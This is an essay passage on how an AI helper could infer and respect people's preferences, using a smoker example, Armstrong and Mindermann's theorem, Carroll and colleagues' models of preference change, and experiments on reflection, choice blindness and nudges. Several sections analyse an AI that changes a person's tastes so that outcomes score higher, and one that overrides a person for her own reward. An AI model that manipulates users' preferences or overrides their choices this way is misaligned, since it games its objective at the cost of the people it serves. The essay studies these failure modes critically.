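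This is both an opportunity and a danger for an AI assistant, because assistants are good at finding words for people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) aims to build on ideas like Taylor's. It argues that a preference ranking records what someone chose but not why, so an addiction looks the same as something they cherish. Adding second-order preferences doesn't solve this, in the paper's view, because deciding which preferences to correct requires standards from outside the ranking. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which specify the form a value must take, much as a grammar does for sentences, and leave the content to the person.

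A richer record would make a practical difference for the smoker. An assistant that knew only that she preferred quitting might offer her nicotine patches for life. That is a decent solution if she is worried about her lungs, but if she dislikes spending her day responding to a craving, the patches leave her as dependent as before. The assistant can find out by asking why she wants to quit. Edelman and colleagues give a similar example of a user who wants "healthy living" and turns out to mean enjoying physical activity, not improving test results.

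Their main example is a method that three of them published in 2024. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, and records as values the criteria that matter to them as more than a means to an end. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combine these judgments into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

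That result is encouraging, but people can find a process fair even if it records their values incorrectly. The interviews screen out slogans and ideology. Some participants who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up attending to whether the girl could consult trusted mentors and connect the choice to her own faith. They may have cared about this all along. But if a believer thinks obeying scripture is the whole point, the interview has replaced her value with a milder one. The designers made the rule that classed her first answer as a slogan. Edelman and colleagues recognize the general risk that an assistant looking for someone's "true" values may project its own interpretation onto that person. They want the assistant to record values in a form people can inspect and dispute, and they describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

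### What the helper still decides

A helper that relies on the smoker's endorsed desires can skip several of the six choices that idealizing her required. It doesn't run a model of her, so it doesn't have to decide how much the model may change, when to stop it or what to do if repeated runs disagree. It can also correct her beliefs about how to satisfy her endorsed desires while still relying on those desires. Frankfurt points out that vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about health.

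This standard is harder to apply to things that a person might care about if she knew them. In a footnote, Frankfurt leaves open whether his account should also cover what people would care about if they were "properly acquainted with it". If the account leaves these things out, the helper has no reason to offer pineapple to someone who has never tasted it, unless that person already likes trying new things. But including them means the helper has to decide what counts as proper acquaintance, which is the problem that ideal adviser theories ran into.

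A person's answers can depend on when and how the helper asks, as with reflective preferences. If a smoker says on Sunday morning that she wants to quit and says the same during a craving, the helper can support her without relying much on its own judgment. But another smoker may endorse quitting on Sunday and, on Tuesday night, sincerely endorse being someone who smokes and enjoys it. Both are her actual attitudes. Unless she has said which to trust, a helper that acts on Sunday's answer is deciding for her which attitude should count.

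## What mathematics shows about inferring and changing preferences

A helper that can't decide between the smoker's Sunday answer and her Tuesday one might hope that watching everything she did for long enough could show which one was the mistake. Two formal results bear on this hope. The first concerns a helper that has to infer what someone wants from what she does. The second concerns a helper that already knows what she wants, but whose actions can change it.

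### Splitting behaviour into wants and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) model a person as two parts in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The *planner*, p, turns those numbers into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and weaknesses. Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour, π, so p(R) = π. They generously assume that the helper already knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. The helper then has to infer p and R from π.

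In the smallest example, the smoker has one choice, to smoke or not, and she smokes. At least three descriptions fit.

| Planner | Reward | What a helper that believed this would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | Smoking 1, not smoking 0 | Keep her supplied with cigarettes |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | Smoking −1, not smoking 0 | Keep cigarettes away from her |
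| Rational | 1 for whatever she does in any situation, 0 for anything else | Nothing, since she always gets everything she wants |

In the last row, she is rewarded for whatever she does. If she swears at an empty cigarette packet, then on that description, swearing at it was exactly what she wanted. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because we can make each description fit whatever she does next by adding another number.

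Reversing the reward and the planner together can also produce descriptions that people would take more seriously than the anti-rational smoker. Suppose a woman smokes at night and throws her cigarettes away on Sunday mornings. On one description, she wants to quit but gives in at night. Reversing both parts gives another description, in which she wants to smoke but loses her nerve on Sundays. The two descriptions predict exactly the same behaviour, and friends who knew her well might argue for either.

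Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Using an earlier theorem, they also show that whatever a helper does, its shortfall is at least half the largest possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

Beliefs raise a similar problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that we can only partly infer an agent's model of the world from its behaviour. When Fred asks for box A, a helper may be unable to tell whether he wrongly thinks it holds the diamond or just likes box A.

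### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often have many explanations that fit the data, and they usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can run one on the other to get the behaviour, so no description can be much shorter than the behaviour itself. The third description in the table comes close to this minimum, since a line or two of code turns the behaviour into a reward. Reversing both parts of a description also takes about a line. A person's real wants and their exact opposites therefore come out about equally simple. (This assumes an ordinary programming language. Someone could design one in which the right description was a single character.)

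They also conjecture that the description most people would find sensible is more complicated than the silly ones, so simplicity would count against it. It would have to specify every bias precisely, including why irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers seem to affect what they will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This part of the argument is less secure, because the shortest description of the smoker's behaviour might use her actual wants and weaknesses. The sensible description would then be about as simple as the silly ones, but simplicity still wouldn't favour it over them, including the reversed description.

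To separate the smoker's errors from her preferences, a helper must therefore assume something that can't be inferred from her behaviour. That assumption will partly depend on who makes it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and an experiment in which some people, after hearing an argument, changed their minds about which choice was rational.

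The result shows only that the helper needs some assumption, which could be as mild as "people usually want what they calmly say they want". Asking her doesn't remove that need, because her answers are also behaviour, and the helper has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. But that assumption gives her much more say than the assumption that every craving is an error.

A very capable AI might also examine a person's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who matches her opponent's bet. She may want the money and think that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that his hand is better. An AI that could read her reasoning could distinguish these cases, because she estimates her chances from the cards in the first and from his behaviour in the second. But to read that reasoning,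 the AI has to know which activity in her brain represents the cards, and working that out requires further assumptions.

### Learning the missing assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Perhaps an AI could learn these assumptions.

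Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a model on examples of behaviour whose goals the researchers already know. The model learns to infer goals directly from behaviour, without a theory of how people err. They prove that with enough examples the method does as well as any method could on new behaviour of the same kind. In simulated robot tasks, the model inferred goals from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

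This is a good answer when nobody disputes the goals. Researchers know what a robot arm is supposed to pick up because they chose the object. But nobody can look up whether the smoker really wants to quit, so someone would have to label cases like hers, and that person would be deciding which of her desires count. Widespread agreement wouldn't make the labels right. In a village where everyone regards sexual desire as the devil's work, people would agree that Watson's ashamed man really wants to be rid of his desire, and an AI that learned from them would conclude the same.

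Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. The weaker of the two assumptions they compare is that she learns from experience, so that her average loss from not always making the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. A helper can then do nearly as well as she does by treating her latest choice as the best one, but it can't work out how much she values each option. For that, it needs the stronger assumption that her choices follow a specific random pattern, in which she picks an option more often the more she values it, and that her estimates of these values become accurate.

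The difference matters because a helper that knows only her favourite option can't tell how much she would give up to have it. Both assumptions also require that people reliably learn from experience which options are best for them. A helper that applied them to someone who had smoked for twenty years would take her habit as evidence that smoking is her best option, which anyone who thinks she is addicted would deny.

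Even a helper with the right description of her may have a reason to override her. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann let a helper either leave a person alone or override her, making her act perfectly on a reward function the helper chooses. If she isn't fully rational and the helper cares only about how well things go by her own reward function, it does better by overriding her, since it can at least make her pursue that same function perfectly. They call this a "darker side" of the case against blind obedience, and acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture self-determination. The smoker who wants to turn down the cigarette herself would have good reason to object to being overridden.

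### Scoring a life when tastes change

Carroll and colleagues set aside the problem of inference and assume that the AI knows everything a person wants or could come to want. Their model contains a state of the world, s, and a state of mind, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event may score well under one state of mind and badly under another. The AI's actions can change both s and θ. To give the AI a goal, its designers have to decide which state of mind's reward function to use at each step. They might use the starting one throughout, for instance, or the one for whichever state of mind the person is in at the time.

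Suppose an assistant plans a man's evenings for a year. Under option A, it leaves his tastes alone, and the year scores 6 by the tastes he starts with. Under option B, it changes his tastes at some point, and the year scores 2 by his starting tastes and 9 by his final ones. A is also what would happen if the assistant did nothing, and each score builds up evenly over the year. The table applies the eight standards that Carroll and colleagues compare.

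| Standard | Option favoured | Reason | How the standard can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting tastes | A | 6 beats 2 | Holds people to old preferences after they have changed their minds |
| Tastes at each moment | A or B | B wins if he has the new tastes for more than four-sevenths of the year | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final tastes | B | 9 beats 6 | Ignores every earlier objection |
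| Tastes he would have had without the assistant | A | Here these are his starting tastes | Gives up on improving on those tastes, and can still encourage unwanted influence |
| Tastes at each moment, with no influence allowed | A | The rule excludes B | Often leaves the AI with little to do |
| Tastes now, looking only one step ahead | A | B's first evening scores lower | Favours things like clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
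| One privileged set of tastes | Depends on the set | Someone has to pick it | The choice may be wrong |
| No set of tastes may rate the result below inaction | A | His starting tastes rate B lower | Often permits only inaction |

Under the "tastes at each moment" standard, if he has the new tastes for a fraction f of the year, B scores 2(1 − f) + 9f, or 2 + 7f, which exceeds 6 when f is more than 4/7. An assistant using this standard would therefore have reason to change him early. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a simple class of cases: if changing someone's tastes raises their average score in the long run, an AI that plans far enough ahead will change them. They think recommendation systems trained on clicks come closest to this standard, and chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers to the standard that uses final tastes.

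The final-tastes standard compares 6 with 9, but the 6 is the man's score for A by his starting tastes and the 9 is his score for B by his new ones. The example doesn't say how the changed man would score A. If he would give it 12, then A is better by both his starting tastes (6 against 2) and his new ones (12 against 9), but the standard still favours B. Carroll and colleagues construct a similar example in which outcomes are scored by the person's tastes at each moment. The person would rather the AI did nothing, whichever state of mind they are in, but the AI influences them anyway because they score everything higher in the influenced state.

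Serving a person's initial preferences can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, and he comes to hate it. The assistant keeps him writing anyway, because his earlier self would have wanted it to. Idealized preferences can go wrong in the same way. Carroll and colleagues class Yudkowsky's CEV as a privileged standard, and note that an AI serving such a standard may still push the actual person away from the privileged preferences.

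Two more of their cases have identical numbers. Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would come to want them. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has some energy she wants the nudges. In both cases, the AI's influence scores −100 when judged by the person's first state of mind and 100 when judged by the second. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no rule that uses only the numbers can do both. Learning more about their preferences wouldn't help, because the AI in this model already knows all of them.

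However, the numbers leave out any wishes Bob and Diana have about how others influence them. Bob may have a standing wish that nobody tamper with his beliefs, and Diana may have chosen the trainer because she wanted someone to push her. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can't state such meta-preferences explicitly. Adding them might settle both cases on the person's own terms, as long as the AI couldn't change the meta-preferences too.

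We could also tell the cases apart by asking what caused the change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that an AI should follow a person's later moral judgments if they are well formed, and perhaps ignore a change if the person didn't consider all the information in front of them. This makes sense for moral judgments, but it doesn't fit Diana well, because she changed her mind by getting up and had no new information to consider.

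The cause of a change in preferences may also be hard to trace. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population rather than one user, and the population's values change with culture and across generations. In such a population, it is harder to say what tastes the man would have had without his assistant, because the friends who influence him may have assistants too.

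### Judging from the final state

Kanwal and Tran object that the last standard in the table would often recommend doing nothing. In their alternative, an AI pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being within several constraints. One of these is *reflective endorsement*:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

τ is everything that happens over the period, and θ_T is the person's preference state at the end of it. D measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back from that final state, and it is high if they would have preferred things to go differently in some readily available way. The tolerance ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will accept.

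Despite its name, the constraint does not require anyone to reflect. The final state is whatever state the person ends up in, whether through careful thought or months of soothing. The constraint is therefore closer to subsequent consent (agreement given afterwards) than to a reflective preference.

Suppose again that option B gives the man evenings he scores at 9, and that afterwards he would give A a 12. If D is simply the difference, it equals 3, so B fails with a tolerance of 1. The assistant could make B pass by giving him better evenings, or by influencing him further until he would give A only 10. The formula treats both solutions alike. Judging options by his final preferences can therefore reward the assistant for changing those preferences, but the constraint gives it no reason to continue once D falls to the tolerance.

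Two of the other constraints partly guard against this. *Epistemic integrity* forbids the AI from making the person's factual beliefs less accurate. That would stop the assistant from lying to the man about what he had missed, but it might not stop an assistant from soothing away someone's worries, as Alice's did with her worries about her health, because soothing need not involve anything false. *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast a person's preferences may move from a baseline, the path they would have taken under some reference policy. This is a stronger protection, but a shift small enough to be allowed could still change the one attitude that would have made him object.

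The formula for bounded influence can also miss some influence because it compares only the person's *average* preferences under the two policies. If an assistant were equally likely to push the man towards opera or the same distance away from it, the average would not change and the measured influence would be zero. Comparing the full range of outcomes would fix this.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that designers still have to choose the baseline, the limits and the tolerances. For the smoker, the baseline probably matters most. If the helper measures its influence by comparison with not intervening, curing her craving counts as a large change to her preferences, while leaving her addicted counts as no change. Kanwal and Tran accept that this baseline is inadequate for addiction, where intervention may be needed to preserve a person's agency. But someone has to decide that her craving is the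 kind of preference a helper may try to change before choosing a different baseline for her.

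## Experiments on whether reflection settles preferences

The helper's choice of baseline or idealization procedure would matter much less if every sensible choice led to the same answer. If the smoker would reach the same view about cigarettes whichever facts she heard first and whoever she talked to, a helper could choose any reasonable way for her to reflect and still be relying on her judgment. Researchers usually test this by randomly assigning people to groups that reflect in different ways and comparing the groups, because one person can't forget the first way before trying the second. Most of these experiments are about moral and political opinions, not what people want for their own lives, and none has people reflect for longer than a weekend.

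### Philosophers and the order of examples

Philosophers should have unusually settled views about hard moral cases, since some think about such cases for a living. The best known case is the trolley problem. In one version, Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path.

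Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people read cases like these changed their judgments, and that philosophers were no less susceptible than other people. In a larger follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether encouraging reflection would make philosophers less susceptible. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated two cases on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Half of them had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case.

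In the third case, Drop, someone pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor under the victim. People rated Switch 3.2 on average when they read it first and 4.2, a harsher rating, when they read it after one of the other cases. The table shows how many people rated both of their cases as equally bad.

| Who answered, and about which cases | Rated them equal, Switch first | Rated them equal, Switch second |
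| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophers specializing in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The people who had to wait spent about twice as long on their answers, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for people who answered at their own pace. Thinking for longer also changed the answers, since only 39% of those who had to wait rated the two cases equally, against 54% of the other group. But the order of the cases affected the answers about as much in both groups.

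Expertise didn't reduce the order effect either. Forty percent of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem, and the order of the cases swayed them about as much as it swayed the rest. The bigger gap among ethics specialists may be chance, since the comparison included only 99 of them. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed these findings.

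A minute and a half isn't much reflection, though many of these people had years of professional thought behind them. The gap of 21 points between the two orders for Push and Switch means at least about a fifth of people would have answered differently if they had read the cases in the other order, but many of the others may have had views that no reordering would shift.

General principles were somewhat more stable than verdicts on cases. The doctrine of double effect says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In 2012, the order of the cases had changed philosophers' support for the doctrine by 16 percentage points, but in the follow-up, support was about the same whether Switch came first (59%) or second (62%). Philosophers' views on a different principle, about harming people face to face, still depended on whether they had read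 about the push or the trapdoor. A helper that asked people for their principles might therefore get steadier answers, but the examples it used could still affect those answers.

### Defending answers they never gave

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, and sometimes presented the rejected face as the one they had chosen. People often failed to notice, and then explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

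Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements, including one that governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. A concealed slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had agreed with surveillance now seemed to have opposed it. When asked to read out and explain their answers, 69% of people accepted at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original answer. People were more likely to catch a reversal if they had given a strong rating, but they missed nearly a third of reversals even when they had given the most extreme rating.

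These people may have had no real opinion, but Hall and colleagues doubt this because the statements included some of the most prominent issues in Swedish public debate, and it would be odd if half the population had no view on them. People may also have trusted what was on the page more than their memory. Those who noticed a problem assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Either way, a helper shouldn't put much weight on a fluent explanation of why someone wants something, since people can give one for a view they rejected a few minutes earlier.

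Accepting a false answer can also change people's later ratings. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues had 140 people on a Swedish campus rate political proposals on a tablet. The software moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale before they reviewed them. Half of the participants only had to confirm their answers, and the other half also had to give reasons. People corrected 48% of the false answers. A few minutes later, they rated the same proposals again. Where they had accepted a false answer, 73% of their new ratings were on its side of the scale, and a week later 41% still were. By comparison, 12% of the unaltered answers had changed sides after a week.

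Those figures probably exaggerate the effect, because people mostly accepted false answers on proposals they felt less sure about. A fairer measure includes every altered answer, even the ones people corrected. By that measure, answers shifted towards the false position by about 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes, compared with unaltered answers, and a shift of about 5 points remained a week later.

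When people had accepted the false answer, having to give reasons increased the shift by about another 10 points at first. This is awkward for the reflective reading, because asking people for their reasons is the most natural way to get them to reflect. Across all the altered answers, though, giving reasons made no reliable difference, perhaps partly because people who gave reasons also corrected slightly more of those answers. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same main results. These findings suggest that reasoning can entrench a mistaken starting point, especially when someone hasn't noticed the mistake.

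AI companies often train assistants on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and a more recent experiment tested judgments of this kind. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online workers each compare 20 pairs of AI answers and explain half of their choices. Four times per worker, the page presented the rejected answer as the one the worker had chosen. The workers failed to report 91% of these swaps, close to the 87% that people missed in the earlier experiment with faces. One worker had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, but after the swap praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

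The workers had little reason to care which answer was chosen, and some may have noticed a swap without reporting it. Nine people who had reported none of the swaps later described the trick in a questionnaire. So Wu's result is mainly about weak preferences that people form quickly. In such cases, people may have no more definite preference for reflection to uncover.

### A weekend of informed discussion

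Deliberative polls give people much more time and information. Organizers survey a representative group of citizens, let them study and discuss the issues, and survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin used this method in September 2019 for *America in One Room*, which brought 523 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend. The voters read balanced briefings, talked in moderated small groups, and questioned policy experts who disagreed with one another (Bzdek 2026, *Can deliberation save democracy?*). The topics were immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.

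*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, reports on a weekend in which Democrats and Republicans discussed 49 proposals. They began with extremely polarized views on 26 of them. By the end, they had moved closer on 22 of the 26, and the movement was statistically significant on 19. A comparison group of 844 voters, who answered the same questions without taking part, barely changed their opinions.

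These are large changes on subjects that people argue about bitterly, and they are good evidence that informed discussion can bring people's views closer together. It is harder to say whether the way people were informed affected the views they reached, because everyone went through much the same process. Testing that would require giving some groups a different but equally fair briefing, or having them hear the experts in a different order. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, later reported an experiment on automated deliberation, which could make such comparisons much cheaper. A helper that serves only one person also doesn't need that person to agree with others. The smoker, for example, could have a settled view about cigarettes that nobody else shares.

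The changes may not have lasted. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page about the event, says that participants moderated their attitudes in the short run, and asks students why people "ultimately went back to their old views". A year later, however, the participants still voted differently from the comparison group.

If people did go back, it isn't obvious which opinion a helper should treat as their considered one. At the end of the weekend they had the arguments fresh in their minds, but they had also spent three days in an unusual setting with strangers who were being polite to each other. A year later they'd had more time to think but had probably forgotten much of the briefing. Whether someone prefers the earlier or the later opinion will depend on whether they think the weekend improved people's judgment or put them under social pressure,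 and the surveys can't settle which view is right.

### AI systems that help people reflect

The interviews about the Christian girl considering an abortion come from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), which tested its method on 500 Americans. Participants could instead discuss a boy who won't do his homework, or a question about the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol. OpenAI's GPT-4 conducted the interviews. The median participant took 15 minutes for the whole process, and 97% arrived at a statement of a value.

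To help participants judge which values were wiser, GPT-4 wrote short stories about a fictional person moving from one value to another. Each arrow in the moral graph marked a move that a majority considered a gain in wisdom. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop (a loop would mean, for example, that people judged A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A). About 70% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values.

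A nearly loop-free graph fits the idea that reflection leads people in a common direction. But GPT-4 decided which values to compare, and the researchers had it write each story so that the change would look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One check would be to have the model write an equally good story about the opposite change and show it to a different group. If majorities approved of both changes, the arrows would mostly depend on which story the model had written. The researchers also didn't ask participants later whether they still agreed.

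Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, studied people's individual values. They asked 21 people at the University of Waterloo to judge whether a simulated apple picker behaved respectfully towards others on the same farm. Each person first commented on a few examples. A language model then guessed what mattered to them, suggested things they hadn't mentioned, and asked whether those mattered too. This took about 16 minutes on average. Afterwards, participants labelled 50 new scenes, and the researchers tested how well a model could predict a sample of those labels. It was right 68% of the time when given the reflective conversation, and 59% when given only comments on examples. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving a self-driving car, and the figures were 65% and 53%.

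The conversations changed some people's views. Seven of the 21 went back over the examples after considering the model's suggestions, as did one of the nine. In interviews, several participants described starting with a simple rule, such as staying in one's own part of the farm, and adding conditions as they went. Some said the model's suggestions had made them reconsider, while at least one kept the original definition. Participants' views still differed. They used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair relied on the same set.

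Participants labelled the scenes straight after the conversation, so the better predictions show only that the conversation helps predict what people will say a few minutes later. They don't prove that reflection revealed what people had valued all along. A model that had put an idea into someone's head would also do well on this test. Blair and colleagues didn't try different suggestions on similar people, or ask anyone again the next day. Nor did the model have to predict people's conclusions before they had reflected, which an idealizing helper would need to do.

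### From a weekend to a lifetime

For near-term decisions, a helper can check whether a view is settled. It can ask the smoker on several days, with the facts in a different order, and see whether her answer holds. It can also ask how sure she is. In the Swedish experiment, people's average confidence was 70 out of 100 for the answers they corrected and 56 for those they didn't, so confidence is a useful but not very strong sign. If her answer keeps changing, more questions may not reveal a hidden true preference, because she may not have one yet.

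Extrapolated volition involves decades of thought by a much better mind, so it's hard to draw conclusions about it from these experiments. Small effects of the route that reflection takes may fade in the long run, as the shift in political opinions shrank by more than half within a week. But the people in that experiment, like the voters in Dallas, had gone back to their ordinary lives, where their friends, their habits and the news presumably pulled them towards their earlier views. A model of the smoker thinking for fifty years would have only the surroundings that the helper gave it, so there might be nothing to pull it back towards her earlier views.

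The effects could equally build up. A person who accepts a principle because of the example she read first may use that principle to judge the next example, and so on for years. The closest thing we have to evidence about this comes from the philosophers, many of whom had thought about trolley cases long before the experiment. Their familiarity didn't make the order matter less. But they were ordinary humans, and a more capable mind might be harder to mislead. Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment gives a small reason to think so, since people with better analytical skills corrected more of the false answers. Such a mind might also be better at finding arguments for whatever it already believed.

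Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could add new values to a moral graph and that humans could check each addition, because participants in their study were able to endorse values that others considered wiser than their own. This would give actual people a say in even distant extrapolations. But it would work only if they could tell a real gain in wisdom from a persuasive story, and a superintelligent AI could presumably write much more persuasive stories than GPT-4 did.

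## Surveys and field experiments on help against one's own impulses

Governments and employers already steer people's choices on a large scale, and some of their advisers have tried to do it on people's own terms. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommended *nudges*, which predictably affect what people choose by changing how the choice is presented, without forbidding any option or changing the costs much. For example, a cafeteria can move fruit to the front of the counter, or an employer can enrol its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein said nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", which is close to a definition of deferential care.

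### Luke, Ted and Mary

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, divides nudges into three classes. In the simplest, people have a clear preference before the nudge. For example, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets. His doctor texts him reminders, and he is glad to get them. Sunstein compares this to a satnav, which has better information about the route than the driver does but lets her choose the destination.

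In the next class of cases, people know they have a problem with self-control. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started and hasn't managed to quit. His government puts pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets. He can't bear to look at them, so he quits, and he is glad. Ted resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and the pictures strengthen the desire he endorses. Sunstein counts this as a success as long as Ted welcomes the pictures both beforehand and afterwards.

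In the last class, the nudge itself produces the preference. An automatic scheme enrols Mary in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap but covers less, and she prefers Bronze. If the scheme had enrolled her in the expensive Gold plan, she would have preferred Gold. She approves of the result either way, so the scheme's designers can't use her approval to decide which plan to choose.

Sunstein accepts this. He thinks the designers then have to ask directly what would be good for Mary, or find out what informed people pick when they choose for themselves. The first option relies on the designers' judgment and the second on other people's, so neither relies on Mary's. He adds that her judgment still rules out some nudges. If a cafeteria moves the salads to the front and a customer takes one and dislikes it, the nudge has failed. But this protects people much less if the nudge can also change what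 they like, and Sunstein himself brings up the end of *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother.

### Judging from inside a context

Sunstein was replying to the economist Robert Sugden, who had argued in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016) that *Nudge* uses "as judged by themselves" in two senses. Sometimes the phrase refers to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. These are idealized preferences, much like those in full-information theories of a person's good. At other times it refers to a preference that people actually endorse, even while they fail to act on it.

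Thaler's dinner guests had a preference of this second kind. They were eating so many cashew nuts before dinner that he took the bowl away, and they thanked him. But a man who has eaten fatty food for years in the belief that his diet is sensible isn't giving in to temptation. Only an idealized version of him, who had absorbed the evidence about heart disease, would call his diet a mistake. Sugden objects that most of the health advice in *Nudge* can be justified only by idealized preferences, while examples like the cashew nuts make it sound as though people had asked for the help.

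In his later reply to Sunstein, Sugden focuses on another of Sunstein's examples, in which Thomas is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation. Thomas follows his doctor's advice, whether it is for or against the operation, when the doctor stresses what he could lose by choosing otherwise. Sunstein assumed that Thomas would be content afterwards in both cases. Sugden points out that shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that emphasizes the risks and wish he had refused. The doctor has only directed his attention, without giving him a new and lasting preference. Thomas's preference depends on the context, so his judgment of what is good for him can't determine the context in which he should judge.

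The doctor could give Thomas both descriptions and let him go back and forth between them. If he settles on an answer, the doctor has a reflective preference to act on, although the experiments with philosophers suggest that the order of the descriptions might still affect his answer. If he doesn't settle, he may have no further preference for the doctor to find.

### Purifying preferences

When a person's choices are inconsistent, economists often treat some of them as errors, work out what the person would have chosen without those errors, and use that as the measure of what is good for them. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this method imagines a perfectly rational agent inside each person, with stable preferences of its own. A psychological shell surrounds this agent, gives it poor information and fails to carry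 out its decisions. Psychologists have plenty of evidence about how attention, hunger and habit affect choices, but none for this inner agent.

Part of the problem is that we can't tell from an inconsistency which choice was the error. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while other students, choosing between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. Already owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but the first figure could be too high or the second too low. In another experiment, workers choosing a free snack for the following week picked unhealthy ones more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Hunger might have distorted their judgment, but they might equally have underrated a chocolate bar when they were full.

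Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the cake would taste and what it would do to his health. If those facts don't settle which option is better for him, he can follow his inclination and take whatever is at the front without an error of reasoning. If he instead insisted on a consistent ranking, he might have to invent one, and it would be odd to call that ranking Joe's hidden preference.

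This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about inferring wants from behaviour, because Joe may have no stable want for even a mind-reading helper to find.

Sunstein answers that we can often reasonably think people have a prior preference that ignorance or bias stops them from satisfying. Luke clearly has one. Sunstein also says that in many ordinary cases, a nudge affects biased or uninformed people and leaves everyone else's choices unchanged. That would give a helper some evidence of what the first group would choose if they knew more, although the evidence comes from other people.

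Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same energy product because the tariffs are confusing. Those tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, but there is no comparable ranking of an apple and a chocolate bar. The smoker's decision has parts of both kinds. She can be mistaken about her risk of lung disease, as a customer can be about a tariff, but deciding how much risk the pleasure is worth is more like Joe's choice between cake and fruit.

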